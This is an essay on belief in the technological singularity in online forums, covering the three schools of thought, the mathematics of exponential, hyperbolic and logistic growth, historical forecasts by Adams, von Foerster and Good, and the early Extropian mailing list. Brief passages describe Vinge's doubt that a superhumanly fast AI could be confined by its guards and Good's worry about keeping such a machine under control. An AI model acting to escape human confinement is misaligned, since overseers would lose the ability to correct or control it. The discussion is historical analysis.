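# Belief in the Technological Singularity in Online Communities, and Its Assumptions about Exponential Growth

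## What singularity believers expect, and three kinds of growth curve

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in a 1993 essay. Believers have since debated it mainly online, first on mailing lists, then on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, and on Reddit's r/singularity. A singularitarian is someone who expects the singularity and acts to bring it about or make it go well.

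In 2026 several heads of technology companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, lists Elon Musk in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI in July and the founders of the payments company Stripe in August. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of "the foothills". In October Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that AI would speed up science as a whole, that people would find the pace disorienting, and that it would bring great wealth and potentially great peril.

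Many believers expect that machines will do everything scientists and engineers now do, including designing better machines, and that a century's worth of inventions will arrive within a few years. They think medicine will then end ageing, goods will cost almost nothing, and people may merge with their computers. Alternatively, they think the machines will pursue their own goals and humanity will not survive.

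### Three meanings of one word

Stripe's founders conceded in their letter to investors that the term "singularity" is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The term already had several meanings long before 2026. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counted nine in the literature, which fall into three main groups. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), later a co-founder of LessWrong, had already described the same three as schools of thought, and LessWrong repeats the division in its reference entry on the singularity. Yudkowsky separated a modest core claim from a strong one for each school.

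Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns extends the exponential growth of computing into the future. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up over time. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can use them to predict roughly when AI will arrive.

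Vinge's event horizon thesis is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would require being at least as clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. The example also shows a weakness in the strong claim, because someone who cannot predict any of the moves may still predict quite safely that Deep Blue will win.

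An intelligence explosion, a term from the statistician I. J. Good, is a feedback loop in which machines improve machine intelligence and each gain speeds the next. The core claim is that minds smarter than the smartest humans would use that advantage to make even smarter minds. The strong claim is that this would work like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, the process would die out after about ten improvements, including the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If it were 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would bring more than a hundred improvements, and the total would keep rising until it met some physical limit.

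The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out any such description. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and outpace the old curve.

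Of the three theses, only accelerating change depends on an exponential trend, and its predicted dates no longer hold if growth slows. The event horizon thesis requires only that some mind surpass ours, by whatever route. Sandberg gives a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below. Suppose that people range from 95 to 105 on some scale and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. Machines would appear to be failing for 95 years, then overtake everyone within a decade. The intelligence explosion thesis requires a feedback ratio above one, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that the ascent need not follow a smooth exponential. Evidence that Moore's law has slowed therefore weakens Kurzweil's dates but not the other two theses, and an exponential chart is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

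The declarations of 2026 mix these meanings. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is the intelligence explosion. Clark means a pace of scientific progress that people struggle to follow. Stripe's evidence, as Kahn reports it, is that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year and that the median new customer earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures may support the idea of accelerating change, but they have little bearing on whether AI systems are building their own successors.

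Others deny that the singularity has begun. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected Altman's statement in the month he made it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus doubts that later generations will ever single out one moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and progress along them is uneven. This objection is stronger against a sharply dated event than against a slow transition that people recognise only afterwards.

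### What the communities share, and where they split

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded after almost a decade of research that every careful account of the singularity has three ingredients: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. The online communities hold a somewhat longer creed. Most of their members believe that:

- machine intelligence is possible, since a physical brain thinks and other hardware could do the same;
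- it is near, within the lifetime of people now living;
- it will improve itself;
- the change will be total and will leave no part of life as it was;
- it can end death and scarcity, or it can end humanity;
- what people do now may decide which.

The belief that the singularity is near matters most in practice. A reader who accepted every other belief on the list but expected the singularity in 2400 could carry on as before. The last belief distinguishes singularitarians from people who only expect to watch the singularity happen. It gives a small group of programmers and forum members a part in the outcome, which helps to explain why they argue so intensely. Worley wrote *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* for readers who already knew transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Its answer to "What is the Singularity?" opens with the rising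 rate of technological progress throughout history, so even activists whose real concern is superintelligence use acceleration to introduce the idea.

Members disagree about nearly everything else, including the speed of takeoff, which is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Sandberg raises the related question of whether one small group will pull ahead of the world or the whole economy will speed up together. Members also disagree about who will become superintelligent. Eden separates a singularity of machines, which writers usually describe as a danger, from a singularity of enhanced humans, which they usually describe as a deliverance from disease, ageing and hunger. He complains that journalists mix the two and leave readers unsure whether the singularity is meant to be good or bad.

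People who share a vocabulary can still disagree deeply about the singularity, as a discussion on LessWrong shows. In the post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a member reviewed the three schools and judged that accelerating change and the event horizon had held up best. The member called the intelligence explosion "interestingly wrong" because larger models did cross sudden thresholds, but each threshold opened a new kind of task without setting off the next. The member also argued that physics limits how fast intelligence can grow. Ordinary computers must spend a minimum amount of energy on every bit they erase (Landauer's limit), so a machine would need far more power to become far more intelligent, and acquiring that power takes years.

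One commenter replied that the physical limits are so many orders of magnitude above present computers that they don't constrain anything of interest, and asked whether an explosion that takes a week instead of a day still counts as one. Another objected that no singularity had happened, so nobody could yet say which school was right. The commenters have the stronger case, because a limit can rule out a fast takeoff only if it is close to what computers can already do, and the post's author did not show that it is. Despite believing in a slow takeoff, the author still put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 30 to 60%.

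### Eschatology, millenarianism and the limits of a resemblance

Belief in the singularity sounds religious to many outsiders because it involves an imminent transformation, a possible end to death and a possible end of the world. They often describe it with two scholarly terms, eschatology and millenarianism. Eschatology is a doctrine of how the present order of the world ends and what follows. Millenarianism is the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth. Its name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars no longer confine the term to Christianity or even to religion. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a critical dictionary of such movements, also covers secular cases and gives strands of Marxism as an obvious example.

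The entry also describes several types of millenarianism distinguished by the scholar Catherine Wessinger. Catastrophic millenarians believe the present order must be destroyed before a better one can come. Progressive millenarians work to transform society themselves, and avertive millenarians believe the right human response can still prevent the catastrophe. Much singularity belief would fit these definitions, with Kurzweil's readers closest to the progressive type and those who campaign against uncontrolled AI closest to the avertive. These categories describe the form of a belief. CenSAMM notes that political writers have also used millenarian language to brand their opponents as fanatics, and anyone using the word neutrally has to avoid this.

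Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, goes further and infers that warnings about superintelligence matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. Thelot describes six stages of a millenarian story and finds all of them in current talk about superintelligence: a corrupted world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. The inference fails on one of Thelot's own examples, a secular rescue in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. A genuine asteroid warning would have most of the six stages, but whether the asteroid struck would still depend on its orbit.

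The essay does contain material for a better argument. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 dates that people have publicly named for the end of the world. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust any date based only on the predictor's insight, though the list is obviously biased, since people can only compile failed dates for human extinction if humanity survives. They are weaker evidence against a forecast whose measurements and reasoning others can check. Critics of such a forecast have to check its measurements.

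Believers have long resented the comparison. Yudkowsky mocked a "fourth meaning" of the singularity, in which crazy nerds await some unspecified huge nerd thing, and observed that it contains none of the three theses. Eden argues that phrases such as "Rapture of the Nerds" discredit the debate without engaging with it, and that critics too often attack the plots of films. Both complaints are fair, but they aren't evidence for a singularity. Most believers have drawn that evidence from growth curves.

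### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let x be the size of something, say the computing power that a dollar buys, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it grows. Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = x₀·eᵏᵗ

Here x₀ is the starting size and k is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every 0.693/k years without end, but it is finite at every date. An exponential therefore has no singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. No date on the curve differs in kind from any other. The "knee" where an exponential chart seems to turn upwards depends on the chart's scale, and extending the chart by ten years moves the knee later.

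Hyperbolic growth does have one. Its percentage rate rises with size:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

As t approaches 1/(k·x₀), the denominator shrinks to zero and x goes to infinity. This happens in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so doubling the chip speed doubles the research speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. All the doublings together take four years, the sum of the infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

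The curve reaches infinity at a finite date if x is raised to any power above 1, not just squared. For a given starting growth rate, that date comes later the closer the power is to 1. If a quantity starts out growing at a rate of 69.3% a year, the date comes after 1.4 years with a power of 2, after 14 years with a power of 1.1 and after 144 years with a power of 1.01. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. Modest changes in an assumption about returns to research can therefore turn a forecast of steady progress into a forecast of explosion.

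Sandberg lists infinite progress among the nine meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. In Solomonoff's model, the twenty-first doubling would have to take about a minute, which is too fast for any chip factory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that if every round of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so there can be no singularity however large each improvement is. Growth may still outrun every exponential. The model can also be useful even though it fails at the end, because the quantity has already grown a millionfold by the twenty-first doubling. If the formula held over that range, its users would have learned most of what they wanted to know.

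Writers disagree about whether the word "singularity" came from mathematics. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces Vinge's usage to the mathematical term for a growth rate that goes to infinity. Eden traces it to black holes, where the event horizon hides whatever lies beyond. The second reading suits Vinge's thesis better, and under it, a proof that no curve reaches infinity would not refute the thesis.

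Critics usually bring up the third law. A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops. Anything made of matter must have some ceiling on its growth. Sandberg notes that even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the space available to it would grow only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outgrows. He finds a ceiling on knowledge less obvious and considers the known physical limits on stored information very high, at about 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram object a metre across.

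Suppose a technology is at 1% of its ceiling and growing at a rate that would double its level every year if it stayed constant. The table compares exponential and logistic growth from this point, both as percentages of the ceiling.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.98% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 7% |
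| 5 | 32% | 24% | 24% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% | 91% |

For three years the two curves differ by less than most measurements of technology could detect. A real observer is worse off than the table suggests, because they must also estimate the growth rate from the data. The first four yearly readings of the logistic process are 1, 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48. An observer with only these readings could fit all four to within 2% using an exponential that grows by 95.5% a year. That is an excellent fit by any ordinary standard, but the exponential predicts about 820% of the ceiling for year 10, when the true figure will be 91%.

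The same ambiguity is a problem for critics. "Every exponential turns into an S-curve" is probably true of physical quantities, but it doesn't predict when growth will slow. In the example, growth is fastest at half the ceiling, after 6.6 years. If the ceiling were ten times higher, that point would come in year 10, and if it were a thousand times higher, between years 16 and 17. Yet with the tenfold ceiling, the reading in year 3 would be 7.9 instead of 7.5, a difference that a single poor measurement would hide. Early data therefore can't show whether growth is about to stall or will continue by another factor of a thousand, and anyone who claims to know needs independent knowledge of where the ceiling lies.

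The percentage growth rate is a better test than the height of the curve. It stays at k in exponential growth, rises with size as kx in hyperbolic growth, and falls steadily as k(1 − x/K) in logistic growth, where K is the ceiling. A slowdown appears first in the growth rate, but at 10% of the ceiling the rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is less than the year-to-year variation for most technologies.

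The test also requires agreement on what to measure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating an opponent of fixed ability have risen exponentially. The two curves differ because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and strength sets the odds of winning. Some papers have relied on the ratings and concluded that chess AI improves only linearly.

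## Forecasts of a final acceleration before the forums, 1904–1993

Vinge's 1993 essay gave its readers two predecessors to quote, the mathematician John von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good. Other writers had forecast a final acceleration of history, and some had calculated a year or even a day for it. Two of their dates, 2025 and 13 November 2026, have now passed.

### Henry Adams and the year 2025

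The American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the power people drew from the world's coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamship, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He wrote that, at this rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power".

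Power that doubles every ten years grows exponentially. It increases about a thousandfold in a century, but this growth has no final date. Adams also doubted that the human mind could keep up, and suggested that if the mind grew like a vegetable, it must reach a limit.

The year 2025 comes from a different calculation, in a later essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). Adams divided history into phases of thought. He supposed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its previous speed, so that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would then last √300 years, which he put at 17.5, and an Ethereal Phase √17.5, or about four. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years,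 the end would come in about 2025 (√400 = 20 and √20 ≈ 4.5). Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, rightly complain that most histories of singularity belief overlook Adams, but they conflate the coal figures and the date.

The method fails for any starting date because the square root of a duration depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last 60 months, or five years. In centuries, it would last √3 centuries, or about 173 years. It is therefore a coincidence that 2025 fell in a period of rapid progress in AI. Adams presented the curve as an ignorant student's guess and left it to physicists to find the true values.

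### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann, his friend of 25 years. Only Ulam recorded it, in *John von Neumann* (1958), written after von Neumann's death. He recalled them discussing how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

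Believers often cite this as the founding statement of their idea, but it is a paraphrase, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge, who quoted it, conceded that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Von Neumann's own essay *Can We Survive Technology* (Fortune, 1955) supports that reading. In it he described a crisis of geography and politics, arguing that the industrial revolution had stayed safe by spreading over ever more territory, and that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, for a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, even infinity. If von Neumann did use those words, he may have meant only that the future would be impossible to extrapolate.

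### A formula for doomsday

Two years after Ulam's memoir, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday*. They calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

They started from the equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because animals in a crowded space compete for food and are easier prey. That assumption produces the logistic curve, and it works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that it holds only for creatures that cannot communicate well enough to cooperate. In the language of game theory, such creatures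 play a game of many players in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can talk, and so they can form coalitions. In the limit the whole of humanity acts as a single player against nature, and each additional person makes the coalition stronger. In that case a should rise with N:

a = a₀·N^(1/k), which gives N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ

Here t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, and the data determine the constants a₀, K and k. The authors collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares:

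N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the choice of the 13th was a joke, because that was von Foerster's birthday.

Parts of the paper are plainly satirical. It assured pessimists that technology had fed humanity for a hundred generations and would for at least three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". As a remedy, it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children.

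The authors also claimed that earlier rulers could have made the same forecast from the evidence of their own day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each margin is roughly 15 to 25% of the time left until the predicted date, so the error in years would have shrunk simply because the date was getting nearer, even if the method was not becoming more accurate. The authors also measured these errors against their own predicted date, since there was no actual event to compare with.

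### How the formula failed

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. It also gives the annual growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth required | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
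| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

For more than thirty years after 1960, the world's population exceeded the forecast. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, so the total alone would have seemed to confirm the theory. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, above the rate the formula required. It then declined while the required rate kept rising, and fell below it in about 1975. The total took another twenty years to fall behind the forecast.

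The reason is that people had fewer children. Better medicine cut death rates first, while birth rates stayed high for a time. Then, as countries grew richer, girls stayed longer at school and contraception spread, couples chose smaller families. The average family is now close to the size the "peoplo-stat" was meant to enforce, and in most countries this happened without compulsion. The coalition theory may have been right that a larger humanity is more productive, but it wrongly assumed that people would use their productivity to raise more children.

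Even without this change, the formula would have broken down before its final date. By 2023 it required the population to grow by about 26% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population, so every one of them would have had to give birth every year, with nobody dying. The population could not have become infinite by the final date because each round of the feedback takes a minimum time, here the length of a pregnancy. The same limit applies to chip factories in Solomonoff's model.

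On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The forecast's margin of error runs until 2032, but no possible birth rate could make it come true by then.

### Yakovenko's refit and the predicted peak

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, plotting 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. On this chart, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line sloping down, which reaches zero on the date when N becomes infinite. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030.

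This confirms part of the 1960 result, since a fit with 65 more years of data moved the date by only about three years. But it also shows that no single law describes two thousand years of growth. Yakovenko found that the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, when growth accelerated abruptly. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, so a forecaster in 1700 using Yakovenko's figures would have predicted a date eleven centuries after 2026. That undermines the claim about Elizabeth I, who had even less data.

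Yakovenko attributes the acceleration after 1700 to fossil fuels rather than to von Foerster's coalitions, because the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Both explanations lead to practically the same equation, so a good fit to the population data doesn't favor either one.

After 2000 the points on the chart rise above the straight line. Yakovenko therefore replaces the formula for 1/N with one that approaches zero and turns back:

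1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

where C is a constant. Far from 2030 the 32 hardly matters and growth is hyperbolic. Near 2030 it prevents 1/N from reaching zero, and the singularity becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people. Yakovenko suggests that the growth process could not become faster than a human lifetime, and notes that twice 32 years is about that long. The United Nations expects the peak much later, in the mid-2080s.

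There are good reasons to prefer the later date. Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical, so it has the population falling as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. That would take about 75 million more deaths than births every year for 32 years. About 130 million people are now born each year and about 60 million die, so even if births halved at once, deaths would have to more than double. The predicted maximum of 8.23 billion may also be too low. The data series Yakovenko used stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and at the recent pace of about 70 million a year it would have passed that maximum around the end of 2025. He allows that the peak may come a decade or two later than 2030. The slowdown is well established, but the formula leaves out the ages of people now living and how many children they have, and the date of the peak depends on both.

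### Could AI restore the feedback?

Yakovenko derives hyperbolic growth from a feedback loop in which knowledge and technology let the population grow faster, and a larger population adds to knowledge faster. The blogger Scott Alexander had used the same loop in his 2019 post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* to bring von Foerster's forecast into the debate about AI.

In Alexander's account, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more wealth, and for most of history more wealth meant that more children survived to have ideas of their own. This feedback loop made growth accelerate. Around 1960 the loop broke because richer families no longer had more children. Economies kept growing, but their growth stopped accelerating. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop. If machines can do research, a society can turn its wealth into more researchers by building more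 machines, and growth can accelerate again.

Alexander's date of 1960 fits the population growth rate, which stopped rising in that decade, better than it fits the total population. Under his argument, the failure of a population forecast does not refute a forecast about AI, because birth rates broke the first loop and machines do not depend on them. The new loop could also run much faster, since copying a program takes far less time than raising a scientist.

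Three centuries of hyperbolic population growth are evidence that a loop of this kind once ran with people in it, but they are weak evidence that a loop made of chips and software would accelerate. For the new loop to accelerate, machines would have to replace human researchers almost completely, since otherwise the supply of people would still limit the pace. Useful ideas would also have to stay easy enough to find that doubling the number of researchers made progress substantially faster.

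### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had proposed a loop without people in it five years after the doomsday paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The famous argument takes up only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
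2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

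The third step follows from the first two if "better" means better than anything people can design. The fourth step also needs a feedback ratio above one, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. Good's definition doesn't guarantee such a ratio, so his "unquestionably" is too strong.

Good's argument also starts with a machine far more intelligent than people, so he needed a further premise to explain how one could be built. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no evidence for the figure. His premise assumes that machine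 intelligence would not naturally stop at the human level, and believers still rely on that assumption when they expect a fast takeoff.

An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world, so Good proposed a "megakeynes", a million times as much, as the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, since the machine might let humanity survive indefinitely or make it redundant.

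He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His description of the machine has held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does, and would be highly skilled with language. He also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio.

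### Vinge names the Singularity

Good had written for specialists, but Vinge named the idea and brought it to a wider public. He first set it out in the magazine Omni in 1983. Fisher and Severini call this the first published statement that the singularity is inevitable. They report that Vinge was more certain of the outcome than of the means, which he called "not important" and said "cannot yet be predicted".

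Ten years later he did describe the means. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by the American space agency NASA, gave four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman;
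- biologists improve the human brain itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since one success would be enough. But the first three, as he said, all rely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would block all of them. He thought the third route was probably easier than pure AI, because it builds on minds that already work. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he decided that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", whose members would still have the competitive instincts that humans evolved.

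Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying the same for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The range was wide, but it can turn out to be wrong, unlike a forecast that is always thirty years away. The event did not happen before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

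Vinge also described what would count against his forecast. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority believed that single neurons compute far more than generally assumed. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would be unable to automate chip design, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, bringing a golden age but also "an end of progress". Clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers kept adding transistors and processors, and total computing power continued to rise.

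Vinge thought it almost impossible to say what would follow the singularity. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. He doubted that people could confine even the weak kind. A captive that thinks a million times faster than its guards can do a year of planning in about 32 seconds of their time.

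He also did not think governments could prevent the event. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that "someone else will get them first". He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government fears it. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules, arguing that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and that competitors would favour the dangerous version.

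Yet Vinge wrote that people were still free to set the initial conditions. Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he argued, though it might not be clear which push was the right one. The notice at the head of the essay allowed anyone to copy it for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it.

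## The mailing lists, 1991–2006

Vinge let anyone copy his essay, and the people who debated it longest already corresponded by email. The Extropians were a libertarian transhumanist group in California, and their mailing list became the first lasting online forum for discussing the singularity. Perry Metzger, a programmer, started the list in 1991, as Max More confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001). More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, led the group and had founded its Extropy Institute with Tom Morrow in 1990 (both men had chosen their surnames). According to the book chapter *The Subculture*, the group was then growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Members had their own handshake, in which two people locked fingers and thrust their hands upwards until their arms were fully stretched.

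Extropians used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean growing order, intelligence and vitality. They hoped to outgrow the human body, live indefinitely and expand into space, and they trusted free markets to make this possible. More told The Observer (1995) that this was a "rational transhumanism". He had been the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Other members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who worked on digital money before Bitcoin, were also members.

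Every message went to every subscriber, and most replies quoted the lines they were answering. Subscribers tried rating one another's posts and limiting their number, but neither worked. In 1998, More announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* that he would split the list into an open one and a "Select" one for paid-up members of the institute. A searchable archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, now holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years, an average of about 35 a day.

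### "Singularity-worship"

The best-known quarrel in that archive began with a publicity drive. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). The announcement offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Twelve days later he asked subscribers to help write a form letter for outsiders. He expected the idea of the singularity to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to remember. Finney (1996) quoted this passage in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* and then discussed what "singularity" meant. Yudkowsky (1996) replied under the same title that he wanted help with the letter, not a discussion. They were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". In the same exchange, a subscriber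 signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) suggested defining the singularity as a poetic term, about as accurate as "sunrise".

Anders Sandberg, who later counted nine meanings of "singularity", posted what he called his bi-monthly reaction: "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" He complained that too many Extropians saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". He thought it was a neat idea that fitted some trends but had no more real support than Marx's dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked to see a well-researched paper if anyone had one.

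On 2 December, Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted and seconded this complaint in *Singularity-worship*. He was distressed that talk of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list. In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is the moment when Christ lifts believers up to heaven. Forste added that there was no agreement on what the singularity was or when it would come, and that even people who agreed on its meaning disagreed about whether it would be good.

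Forste made the comparison two years before the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, who usually gets credit for the joke. The wording that spread was MacLeod's, "the Rapture for nerds", from *The Cassini Division* (1998). Forste was a member of the list, not an outsider mocking it, and wanted it to get back to practical work, such as free software.

Yudkowsky answered within hours. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he denied that he took his views from "the tradition of the Apocalypse" and said he took them from experience. He had learned from reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the work of a smarter person is almost impossible to comprehend, and from writing software that greater ability in a field makes progress there much faster. He concluded, "It follows that there will be a Singularity."

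His conclusion doesn't follow, because his premises describe what a smarter mind would be like if someone built one and leave open whether anyone will. He also dismissed every objection in advance on the grounds that it came from a merely human mind, although his own argument did too.

He had a better answer to the charge that the idea made people passive. He divided problems into those people had to solve to reach the singularity, such as AI and the enhancement of human intelligence, and those they could leave to the smarter minds that would follow, such as reviving frozen bodies. Since the plan was to create transhumans as soon as possible, he asked how it could lead anyone to inactivity. He also said he hated any idea about events later than 2010, because discussing them was futile, but two years later he published *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (1998), a series of "educated guesses" about life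 after the singularity.

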